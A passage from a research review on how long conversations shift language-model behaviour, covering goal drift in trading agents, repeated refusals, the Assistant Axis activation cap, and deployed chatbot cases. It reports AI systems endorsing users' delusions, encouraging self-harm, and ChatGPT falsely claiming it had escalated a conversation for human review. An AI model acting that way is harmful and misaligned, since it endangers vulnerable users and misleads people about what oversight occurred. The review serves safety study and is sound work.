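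Leins and colleagues suggest why their student kept drifting when these models did not. Every reply to a customer who wants to change a flight mentions the flight, which reminds the customer of the goal, whereas the student's friend never restated the character. If this is right, whether drift levels off depends on what the rest of the conversation keeps adding to the context. Some researchers instead attribute drift to fading attention to early instructions, which can be examined with measurements inside the model.

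### Opinions after debate and reading

A conversation can change what a model says is true or right, as well as its manner and character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, gave them something to do, and then asked again. They also tested behaviour with a task in which the model's choice of tool implied a position, such as choosing a vegan restaurant or another kind.

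After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 and GPT-5 did not argue a side, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long texts by conservative or progressive authors, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

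The debate results don't show that debate makes models less safe. They combine moral dilemmas with harmful requests. For the requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases in which one model would help and the other would refuse, so the models always began by disagreeing. Claude often argued that a request was dangerous, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards refusing. The percentages also include answers that would have changed if the researchers had simply asked again without a debate.

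In conversations of two to ten rounds, most changes in the model's stated positions came early, while its choice of tools kept changing as the conversation grew. A tester who asked for the model's opinion after two rounds could conclude that the drift was over when most of the change in its actions was still to come.

Geng and colleagues ran something close to a summary control for the reading task. They either removed the sentences most relevant to each political question or gave the model only those sentences. Across three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90.0% of cases after reading the full text, in 86.7% with the ten most relevant sentences removed, and in 76.7% with only those ten. With only the fifty most relevant sentences, the rate was also 90.0%.

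Geng and colleagues conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than particular statements in it. The Grok results could also have a simpler explanation: a political book repeats its case many times. Removing ten sentences would then leave plenty of others, and any fifty well-chosen ones would be enough, so a short extract could replace the book for this purpose. However, thirty cases are few, and the extracts matched the full text less well in some other tests. An extract also keeps the original wording, which a summary would not, and the study did not include a shuffled version of the texts.

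### Where conversations between models end up

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) followed debates in which two models influenced each other, for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points. If conversations have attractors, the path a conversation takes matters less than it seems, because different paths lead to the same state.

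The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, so that similar replies lie close together. When a model talked to a copy of itself, its replies moved from a shared opening towards a region characteristic of that model. They reached a similar region when the researchers repeated selected runs with new random draws. Replies from different models still moved apart when no model had to argue for or against the topic.

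Pairs of different models partly converged. Ko and Geiping measured this as

contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' last replies to each other) / (distance between their last replies when each talks to itself).

Across 17 pairs, the two models ended an average of 23.6% closer together than they would have been alone. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

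The influence was often one-sided. On a scale from 0 (a model ends where it would have by itself) to 1 (it ends where its partner usually does), Claude Haiku moved by 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano by 0.67. Claude Haiku comments unusually often on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual style, so they were not simply averaging the two styles.

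Calling these regions attractors goes a little beyond the evidence, and Ko and Geiping themselves write "attractor-like". A stronger test would push a conversation out of its region and see whether it came back. In their main checks, they varied the roles and the random draws but did not shuffle the history or replace it with a summary. Similar style also does not imply agreement, since Grok kept an extreme position even where its replies came to resemble its partner's. The main lesson for safety testing is that a model tested only with its own copies, or with one simulated user, may behave differently with another partner.

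### Goals inherited from another agent

Agents sometimes take over unfinished work, along with its history, from a different model. If the first agent has strayed from its instructions, the second may stray too.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed the test that later work builds on. An agent manages a fictional investment fund, and its system prompt gives it a single goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. The user's messages contain news and complaints that favour profit instead. In a harder version, the agent has to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to minimising emissions. Older models such as GPT-4o mini returned to their original goal less reliably the longer they had pursued profit.

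To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with meaningless sentences. Drift rose again, and it rose further when they added more of these sentences. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The scoring is also a problem, because an agent that starts producing nonsense cannot trade and is counted as having drifted even if its goal has not changed.

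In another test, models were given each other's histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after its own history, but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the swap with models from 2025. They scored drift by the share of money in the wrong stocks:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money.

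A fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. All the newer models stayed at or very near zero when they worked from their own history for 30 steps, with profit as the goal and messages pressing for lower emissions. The researchers then gave them a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, which had a long temporary phase.

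This is path dependence in a safety-relevant behaviour, since the system prompt was the same and only the history differed. A test in which each model started afresh would have missed it. But the agents inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript. In the version with the long temporary phase, several invested new money correctly and failed only to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. Their prompt included a sentence requiring the whole budget, including existing holdings, to serve the goal. In another test, leaving that sentence out was enough to make GPT-5-mini drift. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from agents interpreting the task cautiously. All the takeovers under pressure also continued the same history, so repeating them ten times provides little evidence of how often other histories would have the same effect.

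A summary would help to separate these causes. A researcher could give a new agent a few lines stating the current holdings and the goal, without the record of earlier trades, and let it continue. If it then sold the stocks that didn't fit the goal, the examples in the transcript had been keeping the agent from selling them. Neither study of the fund made this comparison or shuffled the history.

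Menon and colleagues tested whether a model's own history can have the same effect. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in most runs. The failures to switch resemble hysteresis, because the old instruction was no longer in the context but its effect remained in the record of the agent's actions.

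The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room than in finance. The agent had to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to go by medical need. Nearly all the models recovered when given GPT-4o mini's drifted history. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund and leaves less room for confusion.

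## What measurements inside the model add

Refusal rates and drift scores describe a model's replies. Researchers who run an open model themselves can also examine the calculations that produce those replies, and these calculations may change during a conversation before the replies do.

### Activations and directions

At each layer, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token in its context. Researchers call each list an activation and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To find a direction in that space for refusal, for example, a researcher averages the activations over many refusals and over many helpful replies, then subtracts the second average from the first. The dot product of this direction with a new activation measures how much that activation resembles those from refusals.

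Measuring a model's activations can settle some questions that behaviour alone cannot. A refusal reads the same whether the model was close to complying or far from it, but the activations may differ. If researchers find a direction in the activations that accompanies refusals, they can add it to the activations while the model is writing, which they call steering. If the model then refuses more often, the direction influences refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

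Measuring a model's activations can show which parts of a conversation affect the model, and whether a summary puts it in the same internal state as the full conversation. A shift in activations over 200 turns is not evidence of a state beyond the transcript, because the model computes its activations from the text in its context.

### When one refusal follows another

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied how often a behaviour continues from one turn to the next, and whether activations explain why it does. They built 20-turn conversations from questions in existing tests, ordered so that each question resembled the one before. Three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters answered the questions. A program marked whether each reply showed the behaviour by searching for set phrases, such as "I cannot" for a refusal.

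The researchers then treated each conversation as a chain with two states, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. For refusals, they added up the two chances of staying in the same state:

trace = P(refuses next | has just refused) + P(complies next | has just complied).

Suppose earlier turns have no influence and a model refuses 70% of requests. It then refuses 70% of the time after a refusal and complies 30% of the time after complying, so the trace is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1. The trace is also 1 for any other refusal rate. A trace above 1 means that behaviour tends to persist.

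On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing and 33% of the time after complying, a gap of 57 points. The trace is the sum of the rates of repeating a refusal (0.90) and repeating compliance (0.67), or 1.57. A second set of harmful requests had a trace of 1.59. Sycophancy persisted less, with traces of 1.33 and 1.14, and factual errors persisted least, with traces of 1.13 and 1.12.

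Simhi and colleagues took the model's internal activation at the first token of each answer. They averaged these activations separately for turns with and without the behaviour, then calculated the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for factual errors. Across the 18 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers conclude that a model can become "geometrically trapped" in its earlier behaviour.

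"Trapped" is a strong word for a trace of 1.57. At that trace, the gap in refusal probability between a conversation that has just had a refusal and one that hasn't shrinks to 57% of its size with every turn, and is only 6 points after five turns. The correlation also depends largely on refusal having both the widest angles and the highest traces. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which may be enough to set their first-token activations apart.

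### Similar questions or a shared history

The high traces could arise without any influence of history, because neighbouring questions were similar. Imagine a model that refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about medicine, whatever came before. If half the questions concern each subject and neighbours always share a subject, the chance of a refusal after a refusal is

(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82.

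The chance of complying after complying is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64. This imaginary model's behaviour doesn't depend on its history, yet its trace is higher than those of the real models.

Simhi and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the questions so that neighbours were usually unrelated. In the other, they looked at the same questions after turns with and without the behaviour, using Llama 3.1 8B and a pool of only 200 questions so that many would recur. The last column is the sum of the two percentages they report for each test.

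| Test | Similar neighbours | Shuffled | Same questions, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Factual errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Factual errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

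The researchers think the drop after shuffling means that history has less influence when the subject keeps changing. The imaginary model would show the same drop, to exactly 1, so shuffling cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Holding the questions fixed is the better control, and it removes most of the persistence in refusals. The gap falls from 57 points to 17 on SORRY-Bench and from 59 to 5 on Do-Not-Answer, though the comparison is rough because the 57 and 59 are averages over three models. Agreement with confident false claims hardly changed, so the similarity of the questions probably doesn't explain that result.

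Even the remaining gap doesn't show that one refusal makes the next more likely, because both the user's request and the model's reply differed in the turn before the repeated question. A request for bomb instructions could make the next question look more sinister even if the model hadn't refused it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to keep the user's earlier message and change only the model's reply, as in the edited replays.

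Questions that appeared in more than one conversation give firmer evidence that history matters. Llama refused in some conversations and complied in others for 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 16% of the repeated Do-Not-Answer questions. The software always picked the most probable token, so nearly all of this variation must come from the earlier turns. The effect is relevant to safety, but it is much smaller than the main traces suggest.

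The angles add little to this. They stayed about the same after shuffling, while the traces fell close to 1, so the angle seems to describe how differently a model represents refusing and complying, not how strongly its history keeps it doing either. Simhi and colleagues also found that when a model switched behaviour, its activations turned only 77% of the full angle on average, as if it kept part of its previous state. But when a model switches between two similar questions, the questions are probably borderline, and their activations would lie in between anyway. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causality, and they did not replace any history with a summary.

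### Attention to the system prompt

Older research examines why models stop following instructions given at the start of a conversation. When a model processes a token, it draws on the earlier ones in different proportions, called attention weights, which add up to 1. As the conversation grows, that total is divided among more tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." (These are not the Li and colleagues who replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged".) Within eight rounds, the models were following their own prompts much less well and had begun to adopt their partner's. The researchers also tracked attention in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. In the one attention head they show, the share of attention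 going to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level within each reply. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, that share would have declined smoothly both within and between turns.

Li and colleagues describe this as "merely the co-occurrence" of two declines. To test the connection, they increased the system prompt's share of attention from *π* to *π*^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. At *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The larger model then followed its instructions better but lost some general knowledge. This shows that more attention to an instruction helps, but it would probably help even if something else had caused the drift.

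Later work supports part of this account. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the activations remained. In trained Pythia and Qwen models, the difference faded roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.55 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Early in training, boosting attention to the prompt to offset the growing context stopped the fading, which supports the idea that attention is a cause. The measurements covered only about 2,000 tokens, and a smaller internal difference does not always mean a change in behaviour.

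Xiang also shows why attention weights can mislead. Models often put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries little information, and information from the prompt can reach the current token indirectly through the tokens in between. *HIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to prioritize system instructions, likewise cautions that attention weights are not strict proof of causation.

Fading attention to the prompt is unlikely to explain all of the decline over many turns. *Rhea* (2025) attributes the decline to three problems: early errors that spread, instructions overwhelmed by the model's own output, and a gradual shift of focus to recent content. Only the last two concern attention to the instructions. The fund experiment by Arike and colleagues is harder to reconcile with attention decay, because an agent drifted much less after meaningless filler of the same length.

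If even part of the account is right, a summary can make a model follow rules more reliably without adding any information. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token rule would receive 0.05% of it in a 100,000-token context and 2.5% in a 2,000-token context. This may be one reason gpt-oss-120b followed a rule placed after a summary far more reliably than the same rule placed at the start of a long history.

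### Finding the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed internal measurement of persona drift. The researchers told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five different system prompts. The researchers discarded the characters that a model did not play convincingly and averaged the model's activations for each remaining one.

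In all three models, these averages differed mainly along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was close to the sober end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over all fully played characters. Steering a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to claim a human past or an invented name.

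They next ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Discussions of coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three well away from it. Ding and colleagues found changes in manner in coding sessions, but their sessions were much longer and mostly used other models, and they compared the replies with replies given after filler.

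### Latest message or accumulated history

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis depended on the user's latest message. They converted 15,000 messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the next reply's position. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

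If so, a tester could reproduce most of the drift by sending one late message in a new conversation. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the latest message contains information about the history. For example, a user who writes "You're still hedging" has already had several cautious replies. The low figure for movement is also unsurprising, since movement depends on the previous position as well, which the latest message doesn't directly show. A direct test would put the same message after several histories and measure the position each time.

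One of the case studies suggests that earlier messages can affect a model's behaviour even when its position on the axis looks normal. The user first told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, with the original instruction still in Qwen's context. Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs, though this was an improvement on its earlier answers.

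### Limiting the movement

Models farther from the assistant end tend to give more harmful replies, but the correlation is only moderate. Lu and colleagues gave models a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

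To find out whether the movement contributes to the harm, the researchers limited it. If *h* is the activation, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and *τ* the lowest position they allow, the rule is

*h*_new = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

The rule raises the position *h*·*v* to *τ* when it is below *τ*, and otherwise changes nothing. For example, if the position is 3 and *τ* is 5, the rule adds 2*v*. The rule acts at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use an assigned character to elicit them, and caused no overall loss on four tests of ability.

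This is good evidence that the direction affects harmful behaviour. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because each prompt contained only a system prompt and a single question. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests, so the real effect may be somewhat smaller than reported.

Only case studies cover long conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama's replies endorsed this. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with the limit in place, the replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The limit applied from the first turn, so the safer ending may have come as much from safer earlier replies in the transcript as from the limit on the final reply.

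### When a direction changes its meaning

A researcher who finds a direction in a model's activations using short prompts cannot assume that it means the same thing 50 turns into a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras. Afterwards, the true and false answers to questions about chakras had switched sides along that direction, while answers to general science questions stayed largely where they had been.

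Another model wrote this conversation, and Gemma only read it, with the replies labelled as the assistant's. In a separate test about consciousness, a live conversation with Gemma had much the same effect as a script. The text alone was enough to produce the effect, as the argument about exact replays implies.

Summaries may not have this effect. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a science-fiction story that it had supposedly written at the user's request, its activations shifted much less than after the conversations, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious. A third-person summary resembles such a story because it describes events without making the model a participant in them. It could therefore contain the same claims as the conversation and still leave the model in a different internal state. However, the stories also differed from the conversations in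 content, which may explain part of the smaller shift.

### Does a summary restore the internal state?

The closest test so far is in mathematics. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. The software then deleted each block from the KV cache but kept the summary's entries, which the model had computed while it could still read the block. Unusually, the system therefore kept internal state after deleting the text that produced it.

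The researchers compared this with a version that used the same summaries but recomputed their entries without the original blocks, as ordinary compaction does. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The summaries' text was identical, so the drop came from the missing context.

Kontonis and colleagues tested what the retained entries contained by hiding a random five-digit code in a block. The summary did not mention the code, but a small program trained on the summary's internal entries identified 60–70% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing. It still identified about a quarter of them from the next summary, written after the block was gone.

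So rereading the summary alone does not return a model to the state it was in when it wrote the summary. The 15-point loss may be larger than it would be in other models, because this one was trained to work with the retained entries. The experiment also did not measure refusals.

The same comparison for a harmful request would take fairly little compute on an open model. A researcher would give the model the request after the full transcript and again after a summary, then compare the activations at the last token before the reply. Computing these activations involves no random sampling, so one run of each would replace the thousands of replies needed to detect small differences in behaviour. Neither *The Assistant Axis* nor *Old Habits Die Hard* made this comparison, though both supply directions in activation space that it could use.

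The full transcript and a summary could place a model at the same point on the Assistant Axis and still differ in whether the model refuses, so a match on that one direction would not show that the summary is sufficient. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, all the differences between characters together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A mismatch would be more useful, because the researcher could restore parts of the transcript one at a time to see which of them removes the difference, then check with sampled replies whether the same parts change the behaviour.

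## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the conversation history. Records from commercial chatbots include conversations that ran for weeks and sometimes ended in serious harm. They are more realistic than the experiments, but they have no control condition.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, shortly after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes the company's post. Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth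 turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the context.

Microsoft's limit on conversation length also gave users less opportunity to provoke the model, so a drop in bad replies would not have shown that the conversation history had caused them. Microsoft published no rates of bad replies. In a follow-up post, it attributed the limit to "a handful of cases" and wrote that its internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. About 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

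### What OpenAI has reported

In August 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation had to be before its safeguards weakened.

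The statement came as a California couple sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Even if the allegation is correct, it would not by itself show that the length of the conversations was to blame.

Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, selected because models were likely to fail in them. It also reported that the updated GPT-5 stayed safe for longer when users asked for self-harm instructions. If these results are right, training can reduce the problem. OpenAI did not report a test that replaced these conversations with summaries.

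In May 2026, OpenAI described a different problem, in which the model gives too little weight to earlier messages. For example, a user might say at turn 10 that they want to die and ask at turn 80 which nearby bridges are highest. The question is harmless on its own, so a single-turn replay would not reveal the danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the starting rates.

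OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI has not reported whether the model replies as safely when given a note as when given the full earlier conversation.

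### The Brooks transcripts

The best-known single case is Allan Brooks's. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

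The flags are evidence that many replies were unsafe, but not that the length of the conversation caused this. Even a rising rate of flags would not be enough to establish the cause, because Brooks's own messages changed over the same weeks.

When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later claimed to have submitted several critical flags for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks's request makes sense without the preceding month of conversation, so a tester could easily send it in a new chat and see whether ChatGPT makes the same false promise.

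### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest published collection of such conversations. It contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the 19 were recruited through a support group. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the cases in which the logs identified the model.

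The researchers developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a suicidal thought or a claim that the chatbot is conscious. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, using the three messages before it as context. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

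These rates are probably too high. In a random sample of 280 messages, each checked for one code, Gemini found a match in 49, while a majority of human raters found one in 25. The rates also describe a group selected for harm, since the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion.

Two researchers checked the most serious user messages by hand and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm soon after 56.4% of these messages and encouraged or assisted it after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%.

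### Whether unsafe replies came later

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Romantic replies may keep users talking, or users who are already attached may both invite such replies and stay longer.

This analysis predicts how much of a conversation remains, but does not estimate whether unsafe replies become more common as it gets longer. Johnson and Huo examined length more directly, in what appear to be the same logs, and found almost no association between conversation length and undesirable replies.

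The rate of unsafe replies could also rise late in a conversation without any effect of history, because the users who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users hold a strong delusion and receive unsafe replies at 20% of turns, while the others receive them at 2%, and that neither rate changes over the conversation. At turn 5, when everyone is still present, 3.8% of replies are unsafe. By turn 200, 90% of the deluded users remain but only 5% of the others, so 14% of replies are unsafe.

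Users can also leave because of what the model says. If they tend to stop after the model challenges them, the long conversations will mostly be ones in which it agreed. Similar selection can happen within a conversation, because ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message. Its exported logs store each version as a branch, and Moore and colleagues kept one branch from each conversation. A user who regenerates a reply until the model agrees can therefore leave a record that makes the model look more agreeable than it usually is.

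### How users and chatbots influence each other

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They used 390,447 messages from 19 people and labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. For a chatbot message, their model is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *α* + *β*_user × *z*_user + *β*_bot × *z*_bot.

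Each *z* adds up the earlier delusional messages from one side of the conversation. It rises when a new one arrives and is then multiplied by e^(−*λ*) with every chatbot turn. *β* sets the strength of the influence, and *λ* sets how fast it fades. An equation of the same form describes the user's messages.

| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Turns until it halves | Average contribution to the log-odds |
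|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest average effect, adding 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional reply, which roughly triples the odds. The statistical model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

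If these influences are causal, less than a tenth of a reply's direct effect would remain after ten more replies. Old replies would then matter mainly through their influence on newer ones, as in the maze experiment.

However, the evidence for causation is limited. A conversation that stays on one delusion for 20 turns will contain runs of delusional messages from both sides, even if neither influences the other. The study of repeated refusals had the same problem, because neighbouring questions were similar. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only whether earlier messages help predict later ones, and that deliberately provoking delusions in people would be unethical. But researchers could test the chatbot's influence on itself without involving a vulnerable person, by editing its earlier replies in a log and sampling its next reply.

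### What the logs leave out

A log may not contain everything the model received. Moore and colleagues removed hidden items, such as system messages, from ChatGPT exports because users never saw them, but these items can affect the replies. ChatGPT can also store memories from earlier conversations.

Some users carried the history into new conversations themselves. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations and revised it along the way. The message was in effect a summary written to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour. Counting turns from the start of each new conversation would miss the history carried over this way.

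The model can also change partway through a conversation. Turley (2025), the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing a system that may send individual messages on sensitive subjects to a different model.

### Replaying real logs

Replaying a log avoids some of these problems because it compares a conversation with a changed version of itself. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 users' logs. At every user message, they gave a model the original text up to that point and had it write one reply. They had GPT-5.1 score the reply for one of 16 behaviours, then discarded the reply so that the next test again used the original text.

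The table shows two of the behaviours. Higher is worse in the first column of figures and better in the second.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

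GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again. They expected a drop because they had chosen excerpts in which the original replies were harmful. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep only the excerpts where it did so most often, the rate in new replies will fall back towards half. The replays also lacked any system prompts, memories and earlier messages that the original model had received, and GPT-4o may have changed between versions. The researchers cannot tell from this study how much each of these contributed to the drop.

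The most relevant test added earlier messages from the same conversation to the excerpts. With 350 more messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0% with the excerpts alone. If the excerpt counts as a shortened version of the conversation, the effect of the remaining history is about 11 percentage points. Testing only the excerpts would have underestimated a serious failure in a fairly recent model. The effect might have been larger for other excerpts, because the researchers favoured ones that made sense without the earlier conversation.

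They then used a regression to separate the effect of added history from that of the share of earlier replies that already showed the behaviour. With that share held constant, every 100 additional messages raised delusional replies by about 4 points and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on assisting harm were indistinguishable from zero. A summary of only how often the assistant had behaved badly would therefore probably miss part of the conversation's effect.

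This seems to conflict with Johnson and Huo's finding that length hardly mattered, but they compared different conversations, whereas Moore, Mock and colleagues varied the amount of history before the same user message. Their replay is better evidence about the effect of added history, though it tested GPT-5.4 on a history written mostly by other models. GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point in its own conversations.

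The 11-point figure has other weaknesses. The excerpts for discouraging self-harm came from only six users, and the model wrote one reply per test. Some conversations did not have 350 earlier messages, so the longer condition used a different mix of cases. The researchers repeated the test using the same excerpts across conditions for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but report no such check for self-harm. They also did not test filler of the same length as the earlier messages, so the effect could come from length, content or both.

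### Simulated vulnerable users

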